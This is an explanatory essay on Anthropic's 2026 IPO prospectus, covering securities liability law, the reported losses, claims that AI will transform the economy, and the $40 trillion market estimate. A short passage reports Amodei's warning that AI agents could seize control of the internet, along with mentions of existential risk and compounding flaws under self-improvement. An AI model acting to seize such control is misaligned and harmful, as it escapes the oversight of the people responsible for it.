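# The economic vision in Anthropic's 2026 prospectus

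## The prospectus, the share sale and the terms needed to read them

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that makes the Claude family of AI models. Researchers founded it in 2021 after leaving its rival OpenAI, with which they had disagreed over governance and AI safety. In November 2026 it sold shares to the public for the first time. *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that this initial public offering (IPO) was the largest on record. A company must publish a prospectus before an IPO, and in its prospectus Anthropic claims that AI will transform the world economy more profoundly than industrialization, electricity and the internet did. The claim became public through Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026), which reported on a confidential draft.

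Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires this kind of company to balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

### What a prospectus is for

Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company may offer shares to the American public only after it files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The usual form for a first sale is Form S-1. Most of the form is the prospectus, the part meant for investors, so people commonly use "S-1" and "prospectus" for the same document. The law requires certain information about the company and the shares, but the company may add other statements of fact or opinion, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Omnicare, Inc.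 v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015).

On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic had to state that neither the SEC nor any other regulator had approved the shares or ruled on the accuracy of the prospectus. That accuracy is tested later, in court, if a disappointed buyer sues. This is the main reason the prospectus contains both a sales case and a long list of risks. Anthropic uses the optional space to argue for buying the shares, while its lawyers list everything that might go wrong to protect the company against such lawsuits.

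Parekh (2026), in *AI*, counted 335 pages in Anthropic's October filing, 94 of them risk factors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, noted that the filing mentions both a coming "age of miracles" and "existential risks to society". Some of the warnings would fit almost any young company, such as those that costs will rise and losses will continue. Others are more specific. Anthropic makes nearly half of its sales through the cloud marketplaces of three competitors (Amazon, Google and Microsoft), and an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies.

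The specific warnings deserve more attention than the general ones, because a boilerplate warning is poor evidence of what a company's managers fear. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing's relevant parts, describes such documents as mostly repetitive boilerplate with some parts that matter.

### Liability, "we believe" and the missing safe harbor

The main legal risk comes from section 11 of the Securities Act, printed in the U.S. Code as *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*. Anyone who bought the shares may sue if the registration statement misstated a material fact (roughly, one a reasonable investor would care about) or left out a material fact whose absence made the rest misleading. The buyer need not prove that anyone meant to deceive. Those liable include everyone who signed the document, the directors, the banks that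 underwrote the sale, and the accountants for the parts they certified. All of them except the company can avoid liability by showing that they had reasonable grounds to believe the statements, in most cases after a reasonable investigation.

Buyers can recover at most the fall in the shares' value from the price they paid, or from the offering price if that was lower. Defendants can subtract any part of the fall that they prove was caused by something other than the falsehood. Buyers must sue within a year of when they discovered, or should have discovered, the falsehood, and no later than three years after the offering.

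If it is clear by 2045 that AI changed the economy less than electricity did, that last limit will prevent anyone who bought shares in November 2026 from suing under section 11 over the prospectus's forecast. The section also applies only to the registration statement as it stood when it became effective, just before the sale, so it doesn't cover the draft that Reuters saw in September or any wording from October that Anthropic later replaced.

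Many sentences in prospectuses begin "we believe", and the U.S. Supreme Court explained the legal effect of those words in its Omnicare decision. Omnicare, a pharmacy company, had written in its registration statement that it believed its contracts were lawful. The federal government later sued it over alleged kickbacks, and pension funds that had bought its stock sued too. The Court held that a sincere opinion does not become an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out wrong. Justice Kagan gave the example of a chief executive who says her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market. If a competitor overtook them a month earlier, she has made a false statement of fact, even if she had not heard the news. She has not made one if she says only that she *believes* they have the highest resolution, and does believe it.

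Investors can still sue over an opinion if the speaker does not hold it or if it contains a false statement of fact, as when the executive adds that her televisions use a patented technology and they do not. A reasonable investor may also take an opinion to imply that the company made some inquiry first, so a company that made none can be liable for not saying so. Omitting a fact that weighs against the opinion is not enough by itself, because investors do not expect every known fact to support an opinion.

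Putting "we believe" before a statement about the future of the economy protects Anthropic if the statement is an honest mistake, but not if it is insincere. The phrase is a drafting habit, so it isn't evidence that Anthropic privately doubts what it says.

Companies that already trade publicly have an additional protection. Since 1995, a statutory "safe harbor" has protected their forward-looking statements, such as revenue projections and management's plans, from private lawsuits under the Act. It applies if the company labels the statement as forward-looking and attaches meaningful warnings, or if the plaintiff cannot prove that the speaker knew the statement was false. The U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements* limits this protection to companies that already have a duty to file public reports, which a first-time seller normally does not. It also excludes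 any statement "made in connection with an initial public offering", unless the SEC provides otherwise by rule, regulation or order. On the text of the statute, then, the safe harbor does not cover the predictions in Anthropic's prospectus. Cooley's *Special Note Regarding Forward-Looking Statements*, part of the law firm's guide to drafting an S-1, is therefore misleading for an IPO, because it describes the statements under that heading as protected.

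That leaves a doctrine created by judges, called "bespeaks caution". Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) says that a prediction is generally protected if it comes with sufficient cautionary language and is made without intent to deceive, though the standards differ somewhat between federal circuits. Both private and public companies can use the doctrine. Anthropic would rely on the 94 pages of risk factors as its cautionary language.

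The law professor Amanda Rose has told the SEC that the IPO exclusion in practice prevents nearly all public projections by management. If she is right, the rules affect which forecasts a prospectus contains. A forecast about the world economy over a generation is safer to print than a forecast of next year's revenue, because it can't fail, or can't fail as plainly, while buyers still have time to sue.

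### From confidential draft to first trade

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC. This gave it the option to go public after the SEC's review but did not oblige it to. Reuters reported on the draft on 28 September, and The Korea Times republished the report.

Anthropic followed with its public filing on 26 October, leaving the price and number of shares blank. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a company must publish its S-1 and earlier nonpublic drafts at least 15 days before its roadshow, the round of presentations to investors.

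Anthropic amended the filing three times in November. The first amendment, on 2 November, added third-quarter results, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Some observers had accused Anthropic of hiding those results in October; Mowshowitz thought it more likely that 26 days had been too short to prepare them to the standard of an S-1. Amendment No. 2 gave a price range of $70 to $78 a share. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) dates it to 10 November, exactly 15 days after the public filing. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) repeated the range on 17 November. The next day the company announced a final price of $83 a share, according to ABC News' *Anthropic announces price of $83 per share for IPO* (2026). Trading began on the Nasdaq on 19 November under the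 symbol ANT.

### Losses on paper and losses in the business

Each version of the prospectus reported a large net loss that made the news, but most of each loss involved no spending. It came from a fair-value charge on convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $100 on a note that converts into ten shares. While a share is worth $10, the note is worth $100. If the share price rises to $30, the note is worth $300, and the company books a $200 loss because it now owes the holder something more valuable, even though it has paid nothing.

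| | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the figures | Draft, reported 28 September | Public filing, 26 October | Amended filing, 2 November |
| Revenue | nearly $4.6 billion | $16.3 billion | $17 billion |
| Operating loss | over $8 billion | $693 million | $567 million |
| Fair-value charge on notes | about $34 billion | $72.4 billion | most of the net loss |
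| Net loss | about $42 billion | $80.7 billion | $23.3 billion |

The operating loss is the better measure of the business because it compares revenue with the cost of running the company. That loss was large in 2025, when Anthropic had $12.65 billion of operating expenses and less than $4.6 billion of revenue, according to Reuters. It nearly disappeared in the first half of 2026. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, then returned to an operating loss in the third.

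Anthropic's operations generated $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of 2026, after using $1.5 billion in the same months of 2025. Cash flow can be positive while the operating result is negative because some expenses, such as paying staff in shares, use no cash. Anthropic also reports an adjusted operating profit of $1.6 billion for the half-year, which excludes share-based pay and non-cash charitable gifts. The unadjusted figure is stricter because it includes share-based pay, which dilutes other shareholders' holdings.

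The $72.4 billion charge accounts for all but about $8.3 billion of the half-year's net loss. Parekh points to another $8.8 billion of expense that also came from fair-value accounting, in this case on agreements to buy notes. Together the two items slightly exceed the net loss, so the $8.3 billion is not a measure of money lost in the business.

The charge grows with the estimated value of the company, which was $965 billion in May 2026. Anthropic therefore had to report a larger loss as investors became more confident in its future.

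### Compute, annualized revenue and addressable market

*Compute* means the chips, data centers and electric power used to train AI models and run them for customers. It is Anthropic's largest expense, at $7.33 billion in 2025, more than half of all operating costs. Parekh calculates that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure fell from about $2.51 per dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Much of its future compute is under *non-cancellable* contracts, which means that Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity (Tully 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*).

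*Annualized revenue*, or run-rate, is the revenue of a recent month or quarter scaled up to a year. For a company growing this fast, it is far higher than the revenue earned in any actual year. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion, or $46.4 billion annualized, while its revenue over the twelve months to the end of June was about $20 billion. The annualized figure assumes that customers keep spending at the latest rate. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* adds that the measure is not part of standard accounting rules and that companies define it differently, with some scaling up recent bookings instead of revenue.

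*Total addressable market* is the yearly revenue a seller would have if it captured all of the market it defines. The figure depends heavily on that definition. A bakery might count all the bread that people in its town buy, or all the food, and the second figure would be many times the first. Total addressable market is an upper limit and includes no estimate of how much the seller will win from competitors, at what price, or when.

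## What Anthropic says AI will do to the economy

### One sentence from Reuters

The comparison with industrialization, electricity and the internet comes from the opening sentence of Echo Wang's September story for Reuters. Wang attributed it to the draft prospectus without quoting it directly. The sentence's words "massive bet" are almost certainly the reporter's, since companies rarely describe their own plans that way to prospective investors. The rest may follow Anthropic's wording closely or summarize several pages. Anthropic declined to comment.

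The Korea Times's copy of the story contains at least one error. It says Anthropic plans to spend $518 billion on cloud, computing and infrastructure obligations "in coming year", but the original story, as quoted in Gruber's *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy* (2026), reads "in coming years". The plural must be right, because $518 billion is more than a hundred times Anthropic's 2025 revenue. By November Anthropic had commitments of $900 billion, of which a little over $70 billion fell in the next twelve months, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). The sentence about industrialization is the same in both versions.

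Reuters' comparison of AI with earlier technologies does not appear in the passages that reporters and analysts quoted in English from Anthropic's public filing of 26 October. The closest is a warning quoted in *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026). Anthropic wrote that AI's economic value may come with disruption "similar to what has happened with previous technologies but greater in magnitude". This ranks AI above earlier technologies, but it names none of them and compares only the disruption they cause, whereas Reuters wrote of transformation in general.

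Anthropic also called AI "one of the most consequential technologies in human history", as quoted in *Anthropic's S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom* (Garfinkle, 2026). This claim is weaker than the one Reuters reported, since AI could fit that description and still matter less than electricity.

The comparison is therefore best treated as Reuters' account of the draft. The same words may appear elsewhere in the October filing. Anthropic may also have softened them before filing, or never used them.

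### Growth and science, "if managed well"

The vision in the prospectus starts from AI's spread through the world economy. In *Anthropic上市与天堂的货币化*, the Chinese version of an essay about the share sale, the historian Jill Lepore (2026) reports that Anthropic considers this spread one of the greatest opportunities in human history to improve how people live and work, and thinks it has barely started. The emphasis on spread makes sense because an invention adds little to output until firms reorganize their work around it. The economic claim therefore depends on adoption as well as on how capable the models are.

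In the passage that Turner quotes, Anthropic says that AI, "if managed well", could speed up scientific discovery, "greatly increase economic growth rates", help cure major diseases, and overcome problems that defeated earlier generations.

The word "rates" makes this a stronger claim than saying that AI will raise output. Suppose AI let every firm produce 10% more with the same staff and machines. Output would rise by 10% over the years firms took to adopt it, and growth would then return to its old pace. A higher growth rate keeps compounding, but AI would have to produce a stream of further improvements to sustain it. That is presumably why Anthropic lists science first.

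Anthropic is more confident about biology than about growth. It uses "could" for growth, but believes AI "will profoundly accelerate the rate of progress in biology and medicine". It lists cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease, rare genetic diseases and the major infectious diseases as conditions that AI might cure. As early evidence, it cites a molecular machine discovered with Claude that "might have the potential" to become a biotechnology tool, "perhaps for gene editing". That discovery is still far from a cure for cancer. Garfinkle noted a more modest benefit on Anthropic's list, shorter lines at the DMV (the state office that issues driver's licenses).

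### Powerful AI and the route to it

Anthropic's goal is what it calls "powerful AI." By Lepore's account, the prospectus defines this as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive abilities of top human experts in most professional and scientific fields and can act on the physical world through robots and other devices. Lepore thinks Anthropic chose the term to avoid the terms "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence," which are vaguer and more contested.

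The term comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and co-founder. *The Adolescence of Technology*, which he published in January 2026, repeats a longer definition from his earlier essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Under that definition, powerful AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can, and can work on a task for hours, days or weeks without supervision. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment. The resources used to train it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work separately or together. Amodei summarizes this as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

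The prospectus definition, as Lepore relates it, keeps the level of skill and the robots but leaves out the number of copies and their speed, which matter most for an economic forecast. A single program as good as the best living chemist would be worth roughly one more excellent chemist, while a million copies working at ten times human speed would be worth ten million. Amodei's expectations about growth make sense only if there are many copies working that fast.

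Anthropic's route to powerful AI begins with software. The company sells mainly to businesses, and its coding tool, Claude Code, drove much of its growth in 2026, according to Inquisitr. It plans to expand from coding and other office work into healthcare, the life sciences, robotics and the physical world more broadly. One tool for this, Lepore writes, is a hardware standard that lets AI agents operate microscopes, robot arms and laboratory liquid dispensers. Claude could use such equipment to run experiments as well as propose them.

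Coding is connected to the rest because Anthropic uses each Claude model to help build the next. AI researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz considers it the core of the business plan, and reads the filing as Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to close the loop. Amodei had made the underlying argument in January, when he reported that AI already wrote much of Anthropic's code and so was speeding up work on its successors. He thought a generation of AI might build the next one on its own within one or two years.

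If that happens, progress in programming would soon lead to progress in medicine and robotics. Otherwise, Anthropic would have to win each new market separately, against companies that already know it well.

### The warning in the same document

According to the prospectus, AI's dangers come from the same abilities as its benefits. In Lepore's account of the argument, building AI means harnessing cognition itself, and people can use anything that powerful for good or harm. Turner quotes the prospectus's examples of harm: criminals or terrorists could use AI for cyberattacks or to design biological weapons, and authoritarian governments could use it to build surveillance states that are much harder to remove.

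Anthropic writes on page 7 of its prospectus that AI's rapid advance "will impact the economy and society in ways that could create significant disruption", a passage quoted by Carpenter (2026) in *AI’s exciting investment opportunity*. This wording presents the impact as certain but the disruption only as possible. Separately, in the risk factors, Anthropic warns that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, sets beside the more usual warnings.

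Anthropic expects much of its progress to come from self-improvement. *Anthropic’s IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) reports the company's warning that it may not notice an acceleration in its development "until after it has occurred", and that a flaw in one model could pass into later ones and compound.

Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks Anthropic plays down the danger considerably in the filing. It mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treats alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) as an ordinary technical problem. On his reading, Anthropic wanted credit for a great mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible.

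Anthropic says in the filing that AI has "unusually large externalities", meaning effects on people who neither buy nor sell it. It concedes that encouraging the good effects and guarding against the bad ones partly conflicts with the incentives of a for-profit company, so the pursuit of profit won't reliably produce the economy it envisions.

### The growth rates in Amodei's essays

The filing's passage on growth gives no number. Amodei has given growth rates elsewhere, though what they apply to has changed over time. *Machines of Loving Grace*, from 2024, described 20% annual growth in the developing world as "a dream scenario", and perhaps a goal to aim for, according to the extract in AI for Less Suffering, a website that catalogs such claims. Half of that growth would come from economic decisions made with AI's help, and half from the natural spread of AI-accelerated technologies.

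In January 2026, Amodei described that essay as suggesting that "a 10–20% sustained annual GDP growth rate may be possible". (GDP, or gross domestic product, is a country's total output.) In that description, he did not mention the developing world or call the growth a dream.

Poor countries can grow quickly by adopting what rich ones have already invented, as China did when it grew at close to 10% a year for about three decades. A country that already uses the best technology has nobody to copy, so 10% growth there would be far more remarkable. At 3% a year, roughly the recent pace of the world economy, output doubles in about 23 years. At 10% it doubles in a little over seven years, and at 20% in under four. After a decade at 20%, an economy would be about six times its original size.

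The earlier figures were absent by June, when Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that he expected AI able to do most cognitive tasks far better than people could bring "extremely rapid and robust economic growth". He had long suspected that AI would reshape all of policy, as nuclear weapons reshaped geopolitics and the industrial revolution reshaped every economic and social issue. This comparison puts AI on a par with industrialization, whereas the sentence from Reuters ranks it higher.

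The *Economic Policy Framework* that Anthropic (2026) published the same month states more strongly that AI "could generate economic growth on a scale the modern world hasn't seen". That would exceed the growth seen with industrialization, electricity and the internet, so the statement is closer to the Reuters comparison than anything quoted from the October filing. However, it concerns only growth and describes a possibility.

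Anthropic also acknowledged there how widely economists disagree. Their models' predictions range from modest growth driven by higher productivity to a doubling of output with collapsing wages. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an Anthropic page with the same title as Amodei's essay, says the company is "less certain about the right answers" on how policy should respond to unprecedented unemployment.

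In the roadshow video in November, Amodei told investors that "if we do this right, we can create an age of miracles", in which humanity solves problems that have eluded it for millennia. Inquisitr reports that he also spoke of managing the risks carefully while running a viable business. The October filing also uses the phrase "age of miracles". The video's "if we do this right" is a condition like the filing's "if managed well", but "we" puts more of the responsibility on Anthropic.

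### Why Amodei expects AI to differ from earlier technologies

Anthropic asserts in the prospectus that AI will matter enormously, and Amodei argues for this more fully in his essays. He starts with farming. About 250 years ago, 90% of Americans lived on farms. Better plows and then threshing machines took over parts of the work, which made each farmer more productive and raised wages. He points out that even when machines do 90% of a job, people can do ten times as much of the remaining tenth. Eventually machines did nearly all the farm work, and people moved to factories and later to offices. Output kept rising, and employment recovered.

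Amodei would bet "pretty strongly" against AI following the same course as earlier technologies. Earlier machines replaced particular skills and left people many others they could use. AI is becoming a general substitute for human labor, so it will also be good at the new jobs that displaced workers would otherwise take. It is also improving faster than earlier technologies did. Developers find its weaknesses and train them away, often within months, whereas the weaknesses of earlier machines left work for people to do. Amodei also worries that AI is advancing from lower to higher levels of ability across many fields at once. The workers it displaces would then be those with less intellectual ability, which is harder to change than a profession.

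If AI can do almost any cognitive work, a shortage of skilled people no longer holds the economy back, and growth can be very fast. For the same reason, many people may have few skills left that employers will pay for. In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. In June 2026 he described the danger as an economy stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting".

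The most obvious objection is that firms adopt new technology slowly. Amodei accepts that some will take years, which is why his forecast about jobs extends to five years although he expects powerful AI much sooner. But he thinks slow adoption will only delay the effects, because startups built around AI will either help older firms adopt it or replace them.

Another objection comes from the theory of comparative advantage. Even if AI is better than people at everything, its advantage is smaller at some tasks than at others, so people can still earn a living doing the tasks where it is smallest. Amodei replies that if AI is thousands of times more productive, even a small cost of dealing with people could make trading with them not worthwhile, and that wages might be very low in any case.

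These replies show only that the usual reassurances could fail. Amodei's evidence is mostly about what AI models can do and how quickly companies are buying them, and he agreed in January that AI was probably not yet displacing jobs.

Amodei also describes regulation in his essays as a bottleneck that better models can't remove. A new drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through American or European regulation. In June, he warned that without reform, a surge of AI-designed drugs would overwhelm the system. The cures in the prospectus therefore depend partly on agencies that Anthropic doesn't control.

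### No date, no growth rate and no test of failure

Outside the prospectus, Amodei often gives timelines for AI progress. In January he saw a decent chance of powerful AI within one or two years and a very strong chance within the next few. In June he thought it was likely if existing trends continued for another year or two. In September he urged the industry to slow down and warned that otherwise AI agents able to seize control of the internet could appear in six to twelve months, according to Inquisitr. The passages quoted from the prospectus give no dates for powerful AI or the growth it would bring.

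They also contain no growth rate. "Greatly increase" could describe a rich country whose growth rose from 2% to 3% and stayed there, which most economists would consider a triumph, or one that grew at 20%. Those two futures would justify very different share prices. The prospectus's $40 trillion market figure doesn't show which growth rate to expect, because it is based on wages rather than a growth forecast.

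Anthropic also named no result that would show it had been wrong, and failure is harder to recognize because the vision depends on the technology being managed well. If growth stays ordinary, Anthropic can say that governments or rival companies managed it badly or, as it told investors in 2026, that AI's spread through the economy is still at an early stage.

The closest thing to a testable forecast is the growth rate of 10% to 20% in Amodei's January essay. Growth that fast in a rich country would be obvious in the national accounts within a few years of starting, as would its absence. But he wrote only that it "may be possible" and gave no year by which it should begin.

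## The $40 trillion market figure

In its October prospectus, Anthropic gave no growth rate but put the opportunity at more than $40 trillion, its value for the work that the world's knowledge workers did in 2025. Knowledge workers work mainly with information, and include programmers, lawyers and accountants. A note on the method defines the value of their work as the wages they earned.

The $40 trillion figure depends on Amodei's argument that AI is becoming a general substitute for human labor. Software companies normally sell tools for workers, so they compete for firms' tool budgets. A company that sells a substitute for the workers can compete for the payroll, which is much larger.

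### From $30 trillion to $40 trillion

The Wall Street Journal reported an earlier version of the claim in August. Corrie Driebusch, citing people familiar with the matter, wrote that Anthropic was likely to tell investors its potential revenue exceeded $30 trillion. *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more* (Dina, 2026) reports that the same people said Anthropic had considered the full scope of work AI models could complete. *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’* (Nolan, 2026) contrasts this approach with starting from a product category such as enterprise software, cloud computing or AI subscriptions.

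Alex Brunicki, co-founder of the investment firm Backed VC, explained the reasoning to Nolan using code as an example. If Claude does a programmer's work from start to finish, he said, its market is "essentially the labor market for that work output".

*硅谷观察｜Anthropic的30万亿美元叙事* (Lu, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, gives an anecdote that fits this picture. An entrepreneur from San Jose had a team of 20 two years earlier. He now gets more done with a core team of two and Claude Code, though he credits AI agents with only part of the change.

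Lu also pointed out in mid-September that Anthropic had not published its method, and advised readers to treat the $30 trillion as the value of work in which AI might take part. The October filing gave a method and a larger figure. Hindustan Times' *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity* (2026) noted that the new figure was well above the one SpaceX had given earlier in the year.

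The market figure rose from "more than $30 trillion" in August to $40 trillion in October. The two are technically consistent, but the gap more likely comes from a change of definition, since the world's payroll did not grow by a third in that time. The August figure reportedly covered work that AI models could complete, whereas the October figure covers everything knowledge workers are paid to do, including the parts AI can't yet handle.

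### What wages leave out

World output is about $120 trillion a year, so $40 trillion is a third of it. The two are comparable because employers pay wages out of what the economy produces. Economists usually put labor's share of world income at a little over half, or somewhat more than $60 trillion. Knowledge workers would therefore earn roughly two-thirds of all labor income by Anthropic's figure. They are better paid than most workers, but the estimate still seems to need a broad definition of knowledge work.

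Even if the wage total is right, it measures what labor costs, and buyers would pay less than that for AI. A firm that pays an analyst $100,000 has no reason to pay $100,000 for software that does the same work, since switching would take effort and save nothing. The ceiling on the price is the analyst's full cost, which is somewhat more than the wage because the firm also pays for benefits, payroll taxes and office space. But the firm would also have to pay someone to check the software's work, which reduces what it would pay for the software.

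Lu gives an example in which AI cuts a firm's cost for a piece of work from $100 to $60. Of the $40 saved, the firm might keep $20 as profit, while $5 goes to a cloud provider and $5 to the maker of a specialized AI agent. Competition would return part of the rest to customers, leaving less than $10 for the maker of the underlying model, such as Anthropic. The example is imprecise, because the firm would normally pay its suppliers out of the $60 it still spends. But Lu is right that savings on wages do not all become revenue for the model's maker.

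A cheaper substitute also shrinks the market it enters. If AI did all the work of today's knowledge workers for a tenth of their wages, firms would spend $4 trillion on it and either keep the other $36 trillion or pass it on to customers as lower prices. To collect the full $40 trillion, AI companies would have to replace every knowledge worker and charge as much as the workers had cost.

Lower prices attract new demand, which is the best argument on Anthropic's side. A manufacturer that once translated its manuals into three languages might translate them into thirty. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is a constant *e* and the price falls to a fraction *p* of its old level, total spending becomes *p*^(1−*e*) times its old level.

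If the price falls by 90%, *p* is 0.1. With an elasticity of 0.5, buyers want about 3.2 times as much work, and total spending falls to about 32% of what it was. With an elasticity of 1, they want ten times as much and spending stays the same. Above 1, total spending rises as the price falls. The elasticity for programming may be above 1, because most firms have long lists of software they would like but can't afford to build. For tax returns it is surely below 1, because people wouldn't buy ten times as many at a tenth of the price.

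Wages in 2025 include none of this new demand. They also leave out manual work, which Anthropic hopes to reach through robotics, and discoveries that human researchers would never have made. The $40 trillion figure is therefore not a strict limit on what AI could be worth.

Anthropic gave no figure for the part of the market that its present products can reach, which would be more useful. That part depends on which work AI can do reliably enough to sell. Lu argues that AI will first take over the work whose results are easiest to check, regardless of how much it pays. Customers can check code by running it and its tests, and if Claude cuts a six-hour programming job to one hour, they can immediately calculate the saving. A finance chief would struggle to put a value on AI making the marketing staff more creative, yet the $40 trillion includes all of that staff's wages. Financial analysis,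 cybersecurity and legal documents could follow code if firms find similar ways to check them.

### From wages to revenue

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The unrounded figure annualizes to about $67.8 billion, or roughly 0.17% of the $40 trillion that knowledge workers earned in 2025. That share was up from 0.02% at the end of 2025, when Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $9 billion.

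A reader can estimate revenue from the wage figure by adding two assumptions that Anthropic left out: the share of the work that AI does, and the price of AI as a fraction of the wage. Multiplying total wages by both gives the combined revenue of all AI sellers. The table applies this calculation to $40 trillion and excludes any new demand.

| Share of knowledge work done by AI | Price at 10% of the wage | Price at 30% of the wage | Price at 100% of the wage |
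|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $40 billion | $120 billion | $400 billion |
| 10% | $400 billion | $1.2 trillion | $4 trillion |
| 50% | $2 trillion | $6 trillion | $20 trillion |
| 100% | $4 trillion | $12 trillion | $40 trillion |

If AI does 10% of the work at 10% of the wage, its sellers take in $400 billion a year. That is 1% of the $40 trillion, and Anthropic would have to share it with its competitors. It is about six times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Nolan reported in August that Anthropic was aiming for yearly sales of nearly $200 billion by about 2030, which would be nearly half of the $400 billion.

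Anthropic could therefore become one of the largest companies in the world even if the market comes nowhere near $40 trillion. But the possible revenues in the table range from $40 billion to $40 trillion, and where Anthropic's industry falls in that range depends entirely on the two assumptions.

Anthropic's share of its market varies widely with how the market is defined. ION Analytics, a financial data and news provider, estimated that $18 billion of revenue in 2026 would give Anthropic about 4% of the enterprise software market, which implies a market of around $450 billion. Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue is already about 15% of that. ION Analytics also cites an estimate of $7.4 trillion for global professional services by 2027, of which the same annualized revenue is about 0.9%. Investors who think of Anthropic as a software company therefore see a firm that already has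 a large share and needs its market to expand, while those who think of it as a supplier of labor see one that has hardly started.

Dina compares the August figure with companies' actual revenue. The 191 technology companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of American shares, had combined revenue of $2.4 trillion in the previous year. The $30 trillion was more than twelve times that, and the $40 trillion is almost seventeen times. Even if AI did all knowledge work at a tenth of the wage, the $4 trillion it would bring in would exceed the 191 companies' combined revenue.

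### Uber, WeWork and SpaceX

Uber made the best-known earlier claim of this kind when it went public in 2019. It estimated its market at $6 trillion by valuing all the miles people travel in personal cars and on public transport worldwide. Some financial analysts dismissed the number as aggressive marketing.

Anthropic's figure has a firmer basis than Uber's in one respect, because it counts wages that employers already pay. Much of Uber's market consisted of trips people made in their own cars, for which most paid no fare. Uber's prospectus was more helpful in also giving a narrower estimate, about $2.5 trillion, for the trips and countries it could already serve.

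In 2024, five years after its IPO, Uber had revenue of about $44 billion, or 0.7% of the $6 trillion. Its customers spent about $163 billion through its apps, including on food delivery. That is the fairer comparison, because Uber passes most of each fare on to the driver, but it is still only 2.7%. People continued to drive their own cars. Uber's shares still more than doubled, from $45 at the 2019 IPO to above $90 in September 2025. Its investors needed Uber to become profitable, which took years, but they didn't need the $6 trillion figure to be realistic.

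The office-rental company WeWork claimed a $3 trillion market in the 2019 offering that it later abandoned. It listed its shares in 2021 by merging with a company that was already public, so Dina is wrong to write that it never made it to market. WeWork filed for bankruptcy two years after listing. Uber and WeWork made similar claims in 2019 with opposite results, so a huge market figure is poor evidence for or against a company.

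SpaceX told investors in 2026 that its market was worth $28.5 trillion. Dina noted that by August the estimate had not kept the company's share price from falling. This shows that investors can hear such a number and still mark the shares down, though a few months of trading can't show whether the estimate was reasonable.

### Hickey's objection and the professionals' models

Reactions to the August report were mostly scornful. Gizmodo's *Anthropic to Tell Investors It Has Potential Revenue* put "Sure, why not?" under its headline but acknowledged that Anthropic was describing a total addressable market.

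Fred Hickey, who edits the investment newsletter The High-Tech Strategist, wrote on X that a $30 trillion market was absurd because annual U.S. GDP was $32.5 trillion. He called such claims "nonsense" and said they let Wall Street and Silicon Valley take money from unwitting investors before the stock market bubble collapses.

The comparison with GDP is weaker than it looks because Anthropic was counting work around the world, and the world's wages can exceed one country's output. If Hickey meant that no company will ever earn revenue on the scale of the American economy, he is almost certainly right, but Anthropic did not predict that it would. His complaint about unwitting investors is harder to dismiss, because a buyer who doesn't know what a total addressable market is could easily mistake the figure for a revenue forecast.

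Brunicki, whom Nolan quotes in the same article, partly agrees. He expects professional investors to treat the number as a kind of mission statement, while individual investors are more likely to take it at face value. The professionals will build their own cash-flow models, using a company's current markets, contracts and upcoming products to forecast revenue over the next five years or so. During the dot-com boom, companies also used imagined future markets to justify their share prices, but Brunicki thinks AI companies are different because many of the leading ones already have substantial revenue. He still expects many of the startups now raising money at valuations in the billions to become worthless.

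Soon after the October filing, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* what a buyer would earn over ten years at a reported price of $2 trillion for the whole company. It assumed that after the next year, Anthropic's revenue would grow as fast as Alphabet's did in its best ten years from a $60 billion start. If the third quarter's slowdown continued, the next year's revenue would be about $82 billion and the buyer would earn 2.2% to 4.5% a year, less than the roughly 5% available from U.S. government bonds. If revenue instead grew at the slowest of eight rates that Cape Fear Advisors measured from the filing, it would reach about $193 billion and the buyer would earn 11.4% to 13.9% a year.

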